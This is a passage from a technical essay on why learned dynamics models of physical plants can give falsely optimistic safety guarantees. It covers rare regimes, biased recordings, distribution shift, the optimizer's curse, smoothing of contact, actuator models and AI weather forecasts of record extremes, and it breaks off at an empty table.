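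Most plants have more than one rare regime. If there are 100, each with probability 0.001 per run, then 1,000 runs miss 37 of them on average, and the next run enters one of the missed regimes with probability 3.7%. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found that this probability can be estimated by dividing the number of regimes that occurred exactly once by the number of runs. Here, about 37 regimes occur exactly once, which again gives 3.7%. But the estimate requires someone to tell the regimes apart in the recordings, because the average error doesn't distinguish them.

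Even when the recordings include a rare regime, they give the network few examples to learn from. An engineer who wants 100 examples of a regime that occurs in one run in a thousand has to record about 100,000 runs. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes this as a fundamental difficulty for self-driving cars, because most of the available data carry little information about safety-critical events.

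### Training and test data from the same careful operators

The calculations above treat the test runs as a random sample of the conditions the plant will face, but recordings of real plants usually aren't one. *NeoRL* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tasks for learning controllers from recorded data, points out that operators of production systems tend to take conservative actions handed down from earlier operators, because experiments are costly and risky. Experiments on robots are risky too, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a robot cannot safely crash thousands of times.

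Suppose the operators of a machine never command more than 60% of its maximum force. Commands above 60% then have probability zero in both the training and test data, so even a million test runs will include none. The 3/n rule still holds, but it limits only how often these operators exceed 60%, not how often a new controller will.

People also intervene before a failure is complete. Kalra and Paddock note that developers almost always test self-driving cars with a trained operator at the wheel, ready to take control. Simulated runs can also be cut short. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) trained models of a simulated helicopter and ended a training run whenever the helicopter strayed too far from hover. Such recordings stop where someone judged the danger to begin, so they contain little or no data from the edge of the unsafe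 set.

### Errors that a single step does not show

Held-out error usually covers a single step, often a hundredth of a second long, and even a very bad model looks accurate over so short a time. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s loses 0.08 m/s per step, so a model in which the brakes do nothing has a one-step error of 0.08 m/s, or 0.4% of the initial speed. The car stops after 2.5 s, by which time the model's error has grown to 20 m/s.

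The score also mixes persistent errors with random ones. Suppose that random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 shift the state at every step, and that the plant neither amplifies nor damps them. A model that predicts the average motion perfectly has a root mean square error of 0.100 per step. A second model that is also wrong by 0.02 in the same direction at every step scores √(0.1² + 0.02²) = 0.102, which is only 2% worse. Over 400 steps, the disturbances partly cancel and add up to about 0.1 × √400 = 2, but the persistent error adds up to 0.02 × 400 = 8, so the first model's prediction is off by about 2 and the second's by about 8.2.

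An engineer can easily detect this error by averaging the signed errors instead of their squares. Over 10,000 samples, the average would be 0.02 with a standard error of 0.001. This works because the error is the same everywhere. If it were +0.02 in one half of the data and −0.02 in the other, the average would be zero, even though a controller might keep the plant entirely in one half.

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards. They trace many failures to engineers training the model to predict well and the controller to earn a high reward, so the model's training doesn't reflect how the controller will use it. Some methods therefore train the model on several steps at once. Wei, Lambert and colleagues also present the counter-argument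 that, in theory, single steps contain all the information a controller needs, provided it fully accounts for the remaining uncertainty about the model. That is rarely possible, because tracking this uncertainty generally takes too much computation.

Testing long predictions is sensible, but it leaves less test data. A thousand runs of 400 steps contain 400,000 single steps but only 1,000 separate full-length predictions. The old controller or the human operator also chose every command in those runs.

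### How a new controller changes the inputs

A new controller issues different commands than the operators did, so it takes the plant to different states. Suppose the model's predicted deceleration is wrong by 2 m/s² in a region that holds 0.1% of the recorded samples and exact everywhere else. Its mean absolute error on held-out data is 0.002 m/s². If the new controller spends 20% of its time in that region, the mean absolute error in use is 0.4 m/s², 200 times as large.

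Ross and Bagnell prove a theorem that contains this ratio. Let ε be the model's average error on the recorded data, measured as the distance between the predicted and the true probability distribution of the next state. Let c be the largest factor by which the new controller visits any combination of state and command more often than the recordings do, and let c′ be the same factor for some other controller that serves as a comparison. If the new controller is the best one according to the model, then its total cost on the plant exceeds that of the comparison controller by at most

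½(c + c′)Hε,

where H depends on the range of costs and on how far ahead the costs count. The bound is tight, meaning that Ross and Bagnell can construct plants for which it holds with equality.

For example, suppose the cost per step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. The total cost then cannot exceed 100, and H is 9,900. With c = 200 and c′ = 1, the bound falls below 100 only if ε is below 0.0001, so a less accurate model has no guarantee. If the controller enters a region that the recordings do not cover, c is infinite.

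The engineer cannot work out c in advance, because the controller depends on the model. Ross and Bagnell therefore run each new controller on the plant, add the new recordings to the old ones, refit the model and repeat. Half of the samples always come from a fixed source, such as an expert's flights, and c then disappears from the bound. In a simulation where the helicopter had to learn to hover, all three of the ways they tried of collecting data led to a good controller with this procedure, but only one did when they collected all the data beforehand. However, the engineer has to run controllers on the plant before anyone has shown them to be safe.

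### How careful recording makes a model optimistic

Missing data alone doesn't favour optimistic errors over pessimistic ones. A network trained without commands above 60% could predict too little force for them as easily as too much. But careful operation can also bias the data that people do record, and this bias favours optimistic errors.

Suppose a drone is 4.5 m from its hover point, and gusts carry it 1 m outwards half of the time and 1 m inwards the other half. The operator takes over at 5 m, and the log omits the step that crossed this limit, so every recorded step from 4.5 m leads inwards. A model trained on the log predicts that the drone drifts back towards hover by itself. The held-out samples come from the same log, so they match this prediction perfectly. Keeping the crossing step in the log removes the bias at 4.5 m, although the model still lacks data from beyond 5 m.

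An operator's skill can have a similar effect. Suppose half the parts on a production line are heavy and need a grip of 30 N, while the rest are light and need 10 N. The operator can tell them apart and always uses the right force, so no part slips. A model that takes grip force but not weight as input learns that nothing slips at 10 N, and it predicts every held-out sample correctly. A controller that always grips with 10 N, perhaps to avoid damage, will drop half the parts.

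*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that if the data contain only one action for each situation, a robot world model can fit the outcome of that action without distinguishing it from the outcomes of other actions. On a real robot arm, a model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations produced success-like predictions for 90% of the failures. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a world model depicts a clean lift of a milk carton that the robot had failed to lift. But *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports that a world model fine-tuned only on successes still generated realistic failures, such as an arm that stops short of its target.

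### Averaging over outcomes

Some optimistic errors would remain even with unlimited data from every regime. Suppose an object slips by 10 cm in one lift out of ten and otherwise not at all, and no sensor reading taken before the lift can predict whether it will slip. As with the slippery patch, the prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean, here 0.1 × 10 = 1 cm. If the safety limit is 5 cm, a verifier will prove that the model never exceeds it, even though the plant exceeds it in 10% of lifts.

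The root mean square error of this prediction is √(0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1) = 3 cm. No model that predicts a single number can score better, so comparing it with other such models does not reveal the problem. Adding the 3 cm to the prediction as a safety allowance gives 4 cm, which is still within the limit. Training on absolute instead of squared errors makes the prediction even more optimistic, because the best prediction is then the median, 0 cm.

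Averaging can also produce a prediction on the unsafe side of a limit. If the object slipped in six lifts out of ten, the model would predict 6 cm and the proof would correctly fail. Whether averaging can raise a false alarm depends on the shape of the safe set. Many safe sets are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two safe states stays inside the set. The average of safe outcomes is then also safe, so averaging cannot raise a false alarm, though it can still hide a violation. For example, suppose a car drifts 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right with equal probability, in a lane that allows 0.8 m. Its average drift is zero, but it leaves the lane every time. An obstacle in the middle of the road makes the safe set non-convex, and averaging can then raise a false alarm. If the car always passes the obstacle on one side or the other, the average path runs into it.

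A model can instead predict a probability distribution, but the distribution needs the right shape. A normal distribution with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm matches the slipping object's mean and spread exactly. It gives a 9% chance of a slip beyond 5 cm, which happens to be close to the true 10%. But it gives only a 0.4% chance of a slip beyond 9 cm, when the true chance is still 10%.

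### The best of many controllers

Engineers usually try many controllers, or let an algorithm do so, and keep the one with the best predicted result. Suppose that 100 controllers all have a true safety margin of 1 m, and that the model's errors in predicting these margins are independent and normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Optimistic and pessimistic errors are equally likely, but because the true margins are equal, the controller with the best prediction is the one with the most optimistic error. The largest of the 100 errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected controller has an average predicted margin of about 2.25 m.

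Now suppose that the safety standard requires 2 m, which none of the controllers achieves on the plant:

| Controllers tried | Average predicted margin of the best | Chance that at least one appears to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1.77 m | 21% |
| 100 | 2.25 m | 90% |
| 1,000 | 2.62 m | over 99.9% |

If an engineer keeps adjusting the controller until the verifier accepts it, she moves down this table. The model's held-out error stays the same however many controllers she tries.

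Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. With three equally good options, the best estimate exceeds that option's true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The excess shrinks when the options differ, because the option with the best estimate is then often the best option. It is 0.54 when neighbouring true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007. The original paper understated the curse, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54, because of a mistake in their simulation.

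A learned plant model's errors are correlated across controllers because every controller is evaluated on the same model. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.75, the winner's average excess falls by half, to 1.25 standard deviations. But a tuning algorithm can try many thousands of controllers, and Ross and Bagnell point out that its search moves toward regions with few data if the model underestimates the cost there.

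A second model, trained on separate recordings, can give a fair estimate of the winning controller's margin to the extent that its errors are independent of the first model's. It can't reliably correct errors about conditions missing from both sets of recordings. Evaluating controllers from recorded data is also hard in practice. On the tasks in *NeoRL*, Qin and colleagues found that existing evaluation methods hardly improved on choosing a controller at random.

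Smith and Winkler correct the estimates with a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, reports that a similar article, co-written by the blogger and published a year after theirs, did the same. The analysis moves each estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when more of the spread between estimates comes from error. In the example, all of the spread comes from error, so the analysis would move the winner from 2.25 m to about 1 m. If the true margins varied as much as the errors, it would halve the winner's lead over the average. To apply it, the engineer has to know how large the model's errors are for the controllers she is comparing, and held-out data from other controllers do not show this.

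### Slopes estimated from samples

Some error bounds account for the gaps between samples. Let L be the plant's Lipschitz constant, its steepest rate of change, and M the model's. At a distance r from a sample, the model error can exceed the error at that sample by at most (L + M)r. An engineer can calculate a valid M from the network's weights but often has to estimate L from the recordings. The simplest estimate is the largest slope between any two recorded points.

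In data without noise, the largest recorded slope cannot exceed L, and with finitely many samples it is usually smaller. Any error in the estimate is therefore an underestimate, which makes the error bound too small.

In one example, a gripper's contact force is 0 up to position 0.50, rises evenly to 1 at position 0.51 and then stays at 1, so L = 100. The samples are at positions 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and so on. The largest slope between neighbouring samples, which the engineer uses as L, is 1/0.1 = 10. The model joins the samples with straight lines, so M is also 10 and the error at every sample is zero. At position 0.51, the engineer's bound on the error is (10 + 10) × 0.01 = 0.2. The model predicts a force of 0.1 there, but the plant's force is 1, so the error is 0.9. With the true L, the bound would have been (100 + 10) × 0.01 = 1.1, which is larger than the error.

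Doubling the estimate of L as a safety margin would raise the bound only to 0.3. The engineer would have to multiply the estimate by eight to cover the error, and could not learn that number from the samples. A very large factor can make the result too cautious to use, as in the toy system of Yang and colleagues. Denser sampling works in principle, but to be certain of having two samples on the rise, the engineer needs a spacing of at most 0.005, or 200 samples per unit of length. If the plant has six state and command variables and the steep part could be equally narrow in all of them, a grid this fine has 200⁶ points, or 64 trillion.

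With noisy data, the estimate can also be too high. If the plant's response is flat, two samples that are 0.001 apart, with measurement errors of +0.01 and −0.01, give a slope of 20.

### Assumptions under which held-out data bound the error

Held-out data can support a guarantee if the test runs are a random sample of the runs the plant will make in service with the same controller. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025), a message to a system safety mailing list, describes the assumption behind Kalra and Paddock's calculation as invariance in the system and the way it is used. The simplest way to meet this assumption is to stop changing the controller and then run it on the plant. If the model error stays within the safety margin in 3,000 independent runs, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that it exceeds the margin in fewer than 0.1% of runs. She has to repeat the test if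 she changes the controller or the plant moves to a different climate. Basic conformal prediction, which turns held-out errors into prediction intervals, relies on a similar assumption.

If she tests 100 controllers and picks one that had no failures, she has to correct for having chosen it from 100. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by 100 is enough, and raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to 7.6/n. Alternatively, she can test the chosen controller on n fresh runs and use 3/n if it has no failures.

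When the recordings come from a different controller, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3c/n, where n is the number of recorded runs and no kind of run is more than c times as likely under the new controller as in the recordings. With c = 20, showing a rate below 0.1% takes 60,000 runs instead of 3,000. But c has to cover whole runs, and the ratios for single commands multiply. A controller that makes each command at most 10% more likely than the operators did can make a sequence of 100 commands almost 14,000 (1.1¹⁰⁰) times as likely.

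Wei and colleagues cite a theorem that limits the gap between a controller's predicted and real performance. It assumes that rewards are bounded, that the model has a small error on the recorded data, and that the new controller's commands are statistically close to the operators'. Suppose the reward is at most 1 per step and each step counts 1% less than the one before, so the total cannot exceed 100. Suppose also that the model is perfect on the recorded data and the operators' commands are normally distributed. If the new controller's commands follow the same distribution, shifted by 0.45% of its standard deviation, the theorem allows a gap of 89. The real gap may be far smaller, because the theorem covers the worst case. Many controllers always give the same command in the same state, and for them the theorem's measure of difference from the operators' commands is infinite.

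These results limit how often a large error occurs or how much it matters on average. Limiting the error in every state requires an upper limit on L from physics, such as the known stiffness of the gripper's fingers, rather than from the recordings. It also requires samples close to every state the loop can reach. If L = 100, M = 10 and the model is exact at the samples, keeping the error below 0.1 takes a sample within 0.0009 of every state.

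If a regime never occurred in the recordings, the engineer can express what she knows from other sources as a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution that describes her knowledge before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such knowledge is especially valuable when an event has not yet occurred, because standard priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting answers. After 1,000 runs without the event, a uniform prior gives an expected probability of 1 in 1,002, and the Jeffreys prior gives 1 in 2,002. The paper also warns against choosing a deliberately cautious figure, which can mislead when someone uses it in a later calculation. If weather records show ice on 2% of days, the engineer can use that figure directly, even if all 1,000 test drives took place in summer.

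## Experiments on smoothing: contact, impact and actuator limits

In the gripper example, the contact force rises within a hundredth of a unit of length, and a model that joins the samples with straight lines misses most of the rise. A neural network could place a steep step between two samples, but training usually steers it towards a gentle slope. Several experiments measure how this affects models of contact.

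### Why training favours smooth functions

Waves of different frequencies can add up to any shape, even a jump. The slow waves give the broad outline, and the fast ones make the jump sharp. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* that networks learn the slow waves first, although these networks can fit random data perfectly.

*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) explains this by splitting the training error into components that shrink at different rates. In the simplest case, each training step multiplies a component by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ falls as the frequency rises. If ηλ is 0.01 for a slow wave and 0.0001 for a fast one, 500 steps leave 0.7% of the slow wave's error and 95% of the fast wave's.

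Engineers usually stop training when the held-out error stops improving, and by then the network may not have learned the fast waves. The remaining error can look harmless even when the network smooths out sudden jumps. For example, ten waves reproduce a square wave with a mean square error of only 2%, but they spread each jump over 5% of the period. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured this bias against fast waves in modern image classifiers, so it also occurs outside theory and toy problems.

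Weight decay adds to the effect. It is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which engineers use to keep a network from fitting noise, and a steep slope needs large weights. Two neurons can produce a ramp of height 1 and width w as

c·max(0, ax) − c·max(0, a(x − w)), with slope ca = 1/w.

Without the constant terms, which engineers often exempt, the penalty is 2(a² + c²), which is smallest when a = c and then equals 4/w. The minimum penalty is therefore 400 for a ramp of width 0.01 and 40 for a ramp of width 0.1. If no sample lies on either ramp, both fit the data equally well, and minimizing the penalty selects the wider one.

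### A cube thrown onto three floors

In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) describe an early controlled test. They simulated a 10 cm cube tumbling onto a floor and varied only the stiffness of the contact. For each of three stiffnesses, they generated 10,000 training trajectories, added small measurement errors, and separately tuned the network's hyperparameters, such as its size and learning rate. The tuning turned weight decay off for the stiffest contact and kept it for the other two.

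Stiff contact is harder to predict for any model, because a tiny measurement error can change which way the cube tips. To separate this effect from the difficulty of learning, Parmar and colleagues ran the exact simulator from the same noisy states. The simulator's one-step squared error was 26 times as large on the hardest floor as on the softest. On the hardest floor, that error accounted for only about half of the networks' training error. The remaining error was nearly ten times as large there as on the softest floor, even with plenty of data.

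More data also helped less on the hardest floor. Going from 50 to 5,000 training trajectories shrank the gap between training and test error less than tenfold there, compared with more than a hundredfold on the two softer floors. Over 50 steps, about a third of a second, networks trained on 5,000 trajectories from the hardest floor predicted worse than networks trained on 50 from the softest, despite having 100 times as much data.

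Recurrent networks, which take the last 16 states as input, had the lowest one-step held-out error and were therefore selected in tuning. On the hardest floor, however, simpler networks that take only the current state as input predicted more accurately over 50 steps.

Real floors are much harder than any of these. Even at the hardest setting, which is close to the simulator's default, the cube sank 12 mm into the floor, while real objects often deform too little to see. The experiment therefore probably understates the problem for ordinary networks. But it has no controller and no unsafe set, and its error measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the errors were optimistic.

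### When a smoothed impact is optimistic

A simpler test in the same paper makes the direction easy to work out. A mass starts 1 m above the ground with an upward velocity v between −3 and 5 m/s, and a network predicts its velocity one second later. The height z follows

z″ = −9.81 above the ground, and
z″ = −kz − 2√k·z′ − 9.81 below it,

where k is the stiffness per kilogram. Parmar and colleagues trained 100 networks for each of two stiffnesses, giving each network 20 noisy training points. The mean square error, measured against the true velocities, was 413% higher at k = 2,500 than at k = 100, or about five times as large.

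According to the equations, a mass with v above 3.905 m/s is still in the air after one second. If v is just above this value, the mass is about to land at 5.9 m/s. On the stiff ground, a mass with v = 3.78 m/s has already stopped by then, so the final velocity changes by 5.9 m/s over a range of only 0.12 m/s in v. On the soft ground, the same change occurs over a range of 0.74 m/s. The chance that none of 20 random training points falls in this range is about 73% for the stiff ground and 14% for the soft ground.

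Suppose the two training points nearest the jump are at v = 3.6 and v = 4.0 m/s, and the network joins them with a straight line. At v = 3.91 m/s, it predicts that the mass is falling at 4.4 m/s, but the true speed is 5.9 m/s. If the safety limit for landing is 5 m/s, this error is optimistic and gives false assurance. At v = 3.75 m/s, the error is pessimistic, because the network predicts that the mass is still falling at 1.8 m/s when the ground has already stopped it.

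A model that predicts the acceleration at each height makes a similar error. A mass dropped from 1 m lands at 4.4 m/s. If the model adds an average upward acceleration of 100 m/s² over the last 5 cm before contact, it predicts a landing speed of 3.1 m/s, with half the energy.

A smoothed model can also be optimistic about one limit and pessimistic about another in the same impact. If the plant has k = 2,500 but the model behaves as if k were 100, a drop from 1 m gives:

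| Quantity | Plant | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak push from the ground, per kilogram | 443 N | 89 N | optimistic about breakage |
| Depth the mass sinks | 34 mm | 194 mm | pessimistic about sinking too far |

Li and Chou (2026), in *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes*, tested robot planning with smoothed contact. In rigid contact, the gap between two bodies multiplied by the force between them is always zero, because there is no force until the gap closes. Li and Chou set this product to a small positive number κ, which makes the dynamics smooth enough for planning software. The force is then κ divided by the gap, so a pusher in the model moves an object that it hasn't reached. The model therefore overstates the push, which is optimistic if the robot has to move the object out of danger, but pessimistic if the object is a glass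 that must not move.

In simulation, two robot arms had to turn and move a bucket. A standard planner found plans that kept every safety constraint in the smoothed model, but 3.1% of them broke a constraint under the unsmoothed dynamics because the arms collided or the bucket fell off the table. Replanning during the run reduced the failures to 1.2%. When Li and Chou calculated the range of possible smoothing errors and planned feedback for the whole range, none of the 1,000 runs failed. They could calculate this range because they had chosen the smoothing parameter κ, whereas a trained network smooths by an unknown amount that varies from place to place.

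### Networks that keep the jump

One way to avoid the problem is to have the network learn a smooth quantity. *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) trains networks to predict the distance between two bodies, and leaves the jump to a fixed rule that allows a contact force only when the distance is zero. An error of 1 mm in the learned distance shifts the moment of contact slightly, but changes the landing speed of a mass dropped from 1 m by only 0.05%. With 60 seconds of real recordings, the method predicted realistic impacts and sticking. However, the engineer has to know a good deal about the plant, and according to Parmar and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *ContactNets*, the method covers only dry friction and impacts without bounce.

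*Generalization Bounded Implicit Learning of Nearly Discontinuous Functions* (2021) gives a theoretical reason for such methods. Losses based on prediction error typically do not tightly bound the error where the plant's response is steep. The paper instead uses a loss that measures how badly a prediction violates the conditions for contact. This loss can tightly bound the graph distance, which is the distance from a predicted point to the nearest point on the true curve. Suppose a model of the gripper places the rise in force 0.005 too far to the right. Its force is wrong by up to 0.5, half of full scale, but its graph distance is at most 0.005. A verifier could cover this error by widening the range of positions by 0.005, which is far less conservative than widening the range of forces by 0.5.

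*Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics* (Allen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023) argues that neural networks don't need special parts to model contact. It uses a graph network, which represents an object as connected points and computes how each point affects its neighbours. The network learned contact without built-in contact rules, and after training on only 8 to 16 trajectories it predicted real cube tosses more accurately than highly engineered robotics simulators did. The paper concludes that rigid contact is not a fundamental obstacle for deep networks with a suitable architecture.

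This result is consistent with the cube experiment of Parmar and colleagues, who tested ordinary networks. Those networks received the cube's position and orientation and had to compute the height of each corner, whereas a graph network can receive points on the cube's surface directly. This difference in input probably explains much of the gap in data requirements. *Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) agrees with Allen and colleagues, and uses a graph network for a robot's contact with the ground while keeping physical equations for its actuators.

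### Contact learning in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, engineers were building learned contact models into general-purpose tools. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (Xu, Heiden and colleagues, 2025) replaced both the dynamics solver and the contact solver of a robotics simulator with a network trained for each robot. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026), which deals with robot hands, is more cautious. Its network predicts only whether the hand is touching the object, because force spikes at the moment of touch are hard for a smooth network to fit and force sensors are noisy. This helps to predict the object's motion, but a yes-or-no signal can't support a proof that the grip stays below a force limit.

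The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists contact among the open challenges for the large world models used in robotics. Another survey, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), notes that a model can predict a hand reaching the right object but get the friction or force wrong. Researchers have responded by making models predict contact explicitly, for example from touch sensors.

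*RiCo* (Ouyang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements. Its network looks for surfaces near each point of an object and combines these local contacts to predict the object's motion. On a simulated benchmark of colliding objects with varied shapes, its position error after 100 frames was 0.111 m, compared with 0.161 m for the best earlier method. Objects also sank into one another further than they did in the benchmark's trajectories. The average excess was 2.2 mm for the *RiCo* network and 268 mm for the paper's own reconstruction of the earlier method.

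They then varied the number of surface points per object:

| Surface points | Position error | Excess depth | Excess share of time spent overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.112 m | 6.2 mm | 23.4% |
| 1,024 | 0.111 m | 2.2 mm | 11.0% |

The position error is almost the same in both rows, but the excess depth differs by a factor of nearly three. Removing the sign from one input, where it indicates which side of a surface a point is on, had a similar effect. Position accuracy declined only moderately, but the excess depth rose from 2.2 to 7.9 mm. An engineer who checks only the predicted paths can therefore miss a large change in how the model handles contact.

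Ouyang and colleagues also tested their network on a real billiard table, after training it only in simulation. After 100 frames, its position error was 272 mm, compared with 183 mm for an ordinary physics engine. They suspect that the camera located the balls inaccurately, which would affect both figures. The method doesn't yet cover deformable objects or machines with actuators.

Specialised networks have therefore overcome much of the difficulty that Parmar and colleagues found, at least in simulation and on simple real objects, but an engineer who trains an ordinary network on a robot's recorded states still faces all of it.

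### Actuators in legged robots

Smoothing affects an actuator limit differently from an impact, because the force curve has a kink at the limit, not a jump. The actuator sat(u) from the control theory example delivers at most 1. At u = 1, a model that averages over commands from 0.8 to 1.2 predicts a force of 0.95, while the actuator delivers 1. This error is pessimistic if safety depends on having enough force. The optimistic error in that example came from extrapolating beyond the recorded commands.

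*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the actuator model can matter on hardware. The team trained controllers in simulation for ANYmal, a dog-sized, four-legged robot whose motors drive the joints through springs. They used physical equations to model the body and its contact with the ground, but considered the actuators nearly impossible to model accurately by hand. So they trained a small network to predict each joint's torque from its current position error and velocity and the same values 10 and 20 ms earlier. The earlier values let the network account for delay.

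For comparison, they trained controllers with two other actuator models. One assumed that the actuators respond instantly and without limit. The other was a hand-built model with several sources of delay, which they had tuned for more than a week. With either controller, the real robot's legs shook violently and it fell before completing a step. With the controller trained on the learned actuator model, the robot walked for five minutes without a failure.

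Hwangbo and colleagues say the shaking was probably due to delays that the models did not represent properly. This fits the delay-margin calculation, in which a few milliseconds of unmodelled delay destabilise a fast loop. It isn't proof, because the models also differed in other ways, such as how the springs behaved. Nobody had tried to prove the controllers safe, either. Still, in the hardware trial, a controller that worked on an optimistic actuator model failed immediately on the plant.

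The recordings for the learned model took less than four minutes. The team moved the feet in waves at 1 to 25 cycles per second and pushed the robot by hand. They found that recordings had to cover a wide range of frequencies, or the learned model produced unnatural oscillations even in simulation. When a trained controller then chose the commands, the model's errors grew:

| Actuator model | Average torque error, held-out data | Average torque error, trained controllers |
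|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.74 Nm | 0.97 Nm |
| Instant and unlimited | 3.55 Nm | 5.74 Nm |

The learned model's error rose by 31% because the new controllers moved the joints differently than in the recorded foot waves. The increase did no visible harm here, perhaps because the team also varied the robot's simulated mass and dimensions during training to make the controllers conservative.

Another controller ran fast enough to reach the hardware's limits of 40 Nm of torque and 12 rad/s of joint speed. It ran at 1.58 m/s in simulation and 1.5 m/s on the robot, so the simulator overestimated its speed by about 5%. The outputs of the neurons in the actuator network level off for large inputs, so the predicted torque is bounded. But the design doesn't set that bound at 40 Nm, so an engineer who needs the 40 Nm limit in a proof should add it explicitly.

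### Models built to be stable

Some networks build a much stronger assumption into the learned dynamics. Kolter and Manek (2019), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, train two networks together. One gives a nominal prediction f̂(x) of how the state changes, and the other gives a Lyapunov function V(x), an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The model then corrects the nominal prediction wherever V would not fall fast enough:

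f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V · max(0, ∇V·f̂ + αV) / |∇V|²,

where α is the required rate of decay. As *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models* (2022) puts it, the learned dynamics are globally exponentially stable, which means that the state approaches the target at least exponentially fast from every starting point.

This is useful if the plant is stable. An ordinary network might predict that a pendulum with friction gains energy and swings higher and higher, and the correction rules this out. But the correction also prevents the model from representing an unstable plant. Suppose the plant is x′ = x, which moves away from zero, and the nominal network has learned this exactly. With V = x² and α = 2, the term inside the maximum is 2x² + 2x² = 4x², so the correction is 2x and the model becomes f(x) = x − 2x = −x. The model predicts that the state returns to zero as fast as the plant moves away from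 it.

Held-out data would expose this error if the recordings showed the plant diverging. But in the actuator-limit example, the controller keeps every recorded state below 0.5, where the closed loop returns to zero. A stable-by-construction model can fit these recordings exactly, yet it must also predict that the state returns to zero from x = 1.1, where the plant diverges. The stability theorem holds for the model whatever recordings it is fitted to, even those of an unstable plant, so it provides no evidence about the plant.

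*Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) extends the idea to control by training the dynamics model, the controller and the Lyapunov function together. This guarantees that the modelled closed loop is stable, but the guarantee applies to the real one only if the model is accurate enough wherever the controller takes the plant. An engineer can partly check this by recording how much the correction changes the nominal prediction at each state. A large change near recorded states suggests that the data conflict with the stability requirement. Far from recorded states, a small change is only weak evidence that the model is accurate, because the nominal prediction is itself an extrapolation.

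## Experiments on missing regimes: extreme weather and robot failures

A learned model extrapolates when the plant is far from the conditions in its training data, and engineers often find out whether the extrapolation was optimistic only when the plant reaches those conditions. Experiments on extreme weather and robot failures measure what networks predict where their training data are thin. Local weather records are broken every year, and meteorologists can compare each new record with what a network forecast. Robot researchers have to produce the missing conditions on purpose, for example by making a robot let go of a cup too early. Neither kind of experiment includes a safety proof, and weather models also have no controller.

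### Storms and records outside the training data

An AI weather model is a learned plant model of the atmosphere. It predicts the state of the whole atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from the current state, then uses that prediction as its next input. It is trained on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. Such networks now often have lower average error than the best physics-based models. Weather forecasting is a milder test than a control loop, because no controller can push the atmosphere towards states that the network gets wrong. Underforecasting a storm or a heatwave is still an optimistic error for forecasters who issue warnings.

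For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately withheld strong cyclones from a network's training data, then tested it on such storms. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the cyclone study, cite it as part of the evidence that AI weather models cannot forecast unprecedented extremes. They add that these networks can learn from similar events in other regions, so an event that is new to one place may still resemble events in the training data from another.

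*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhongwei Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of model on record temperatures and winds that occurred around the world. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, especially for heat.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusions drawn from such comparisons. Suppose that on days like tomorrow the temperature reaches 36, 38 or 40 °C with equal probability, and the local record is 39 °C. A network trained on squared error predicts the average, 38 °C, every time, so it never forecasts a record, although a third of such days bring one. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible outcome instead of an average, so it forecasts records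 about as often as they occur, even if it picks the wrong days. According to Wessel and colleagues, earlier studies mostly tested AI models that give a single forecast, and often compared them with a single high-resolution run of a physics-based model.

Restricting the comparison to days that broke a heat record makes it less fair, because it favours forecasts that are too warm. A forecaster who added 2 °C to every forecast would usually seem more accurate on those days and less accurate on all the others.

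To avoid both problems, Wessel and colleagues compared probability forecasts. They tested two AI models that produce many possible futures, WeatherGen (also known as GenCast) and WeatherNext2, against the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a set of physics-based runs from slightly different starting states. They also included a version of that ensemble with a standard statistical correction. They defined a record as any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour, so the thresholds did not depend on the test year. They scored each system's forecasts of records with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 otherwise).

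| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records observed per record forecast | Records hotter than every run in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
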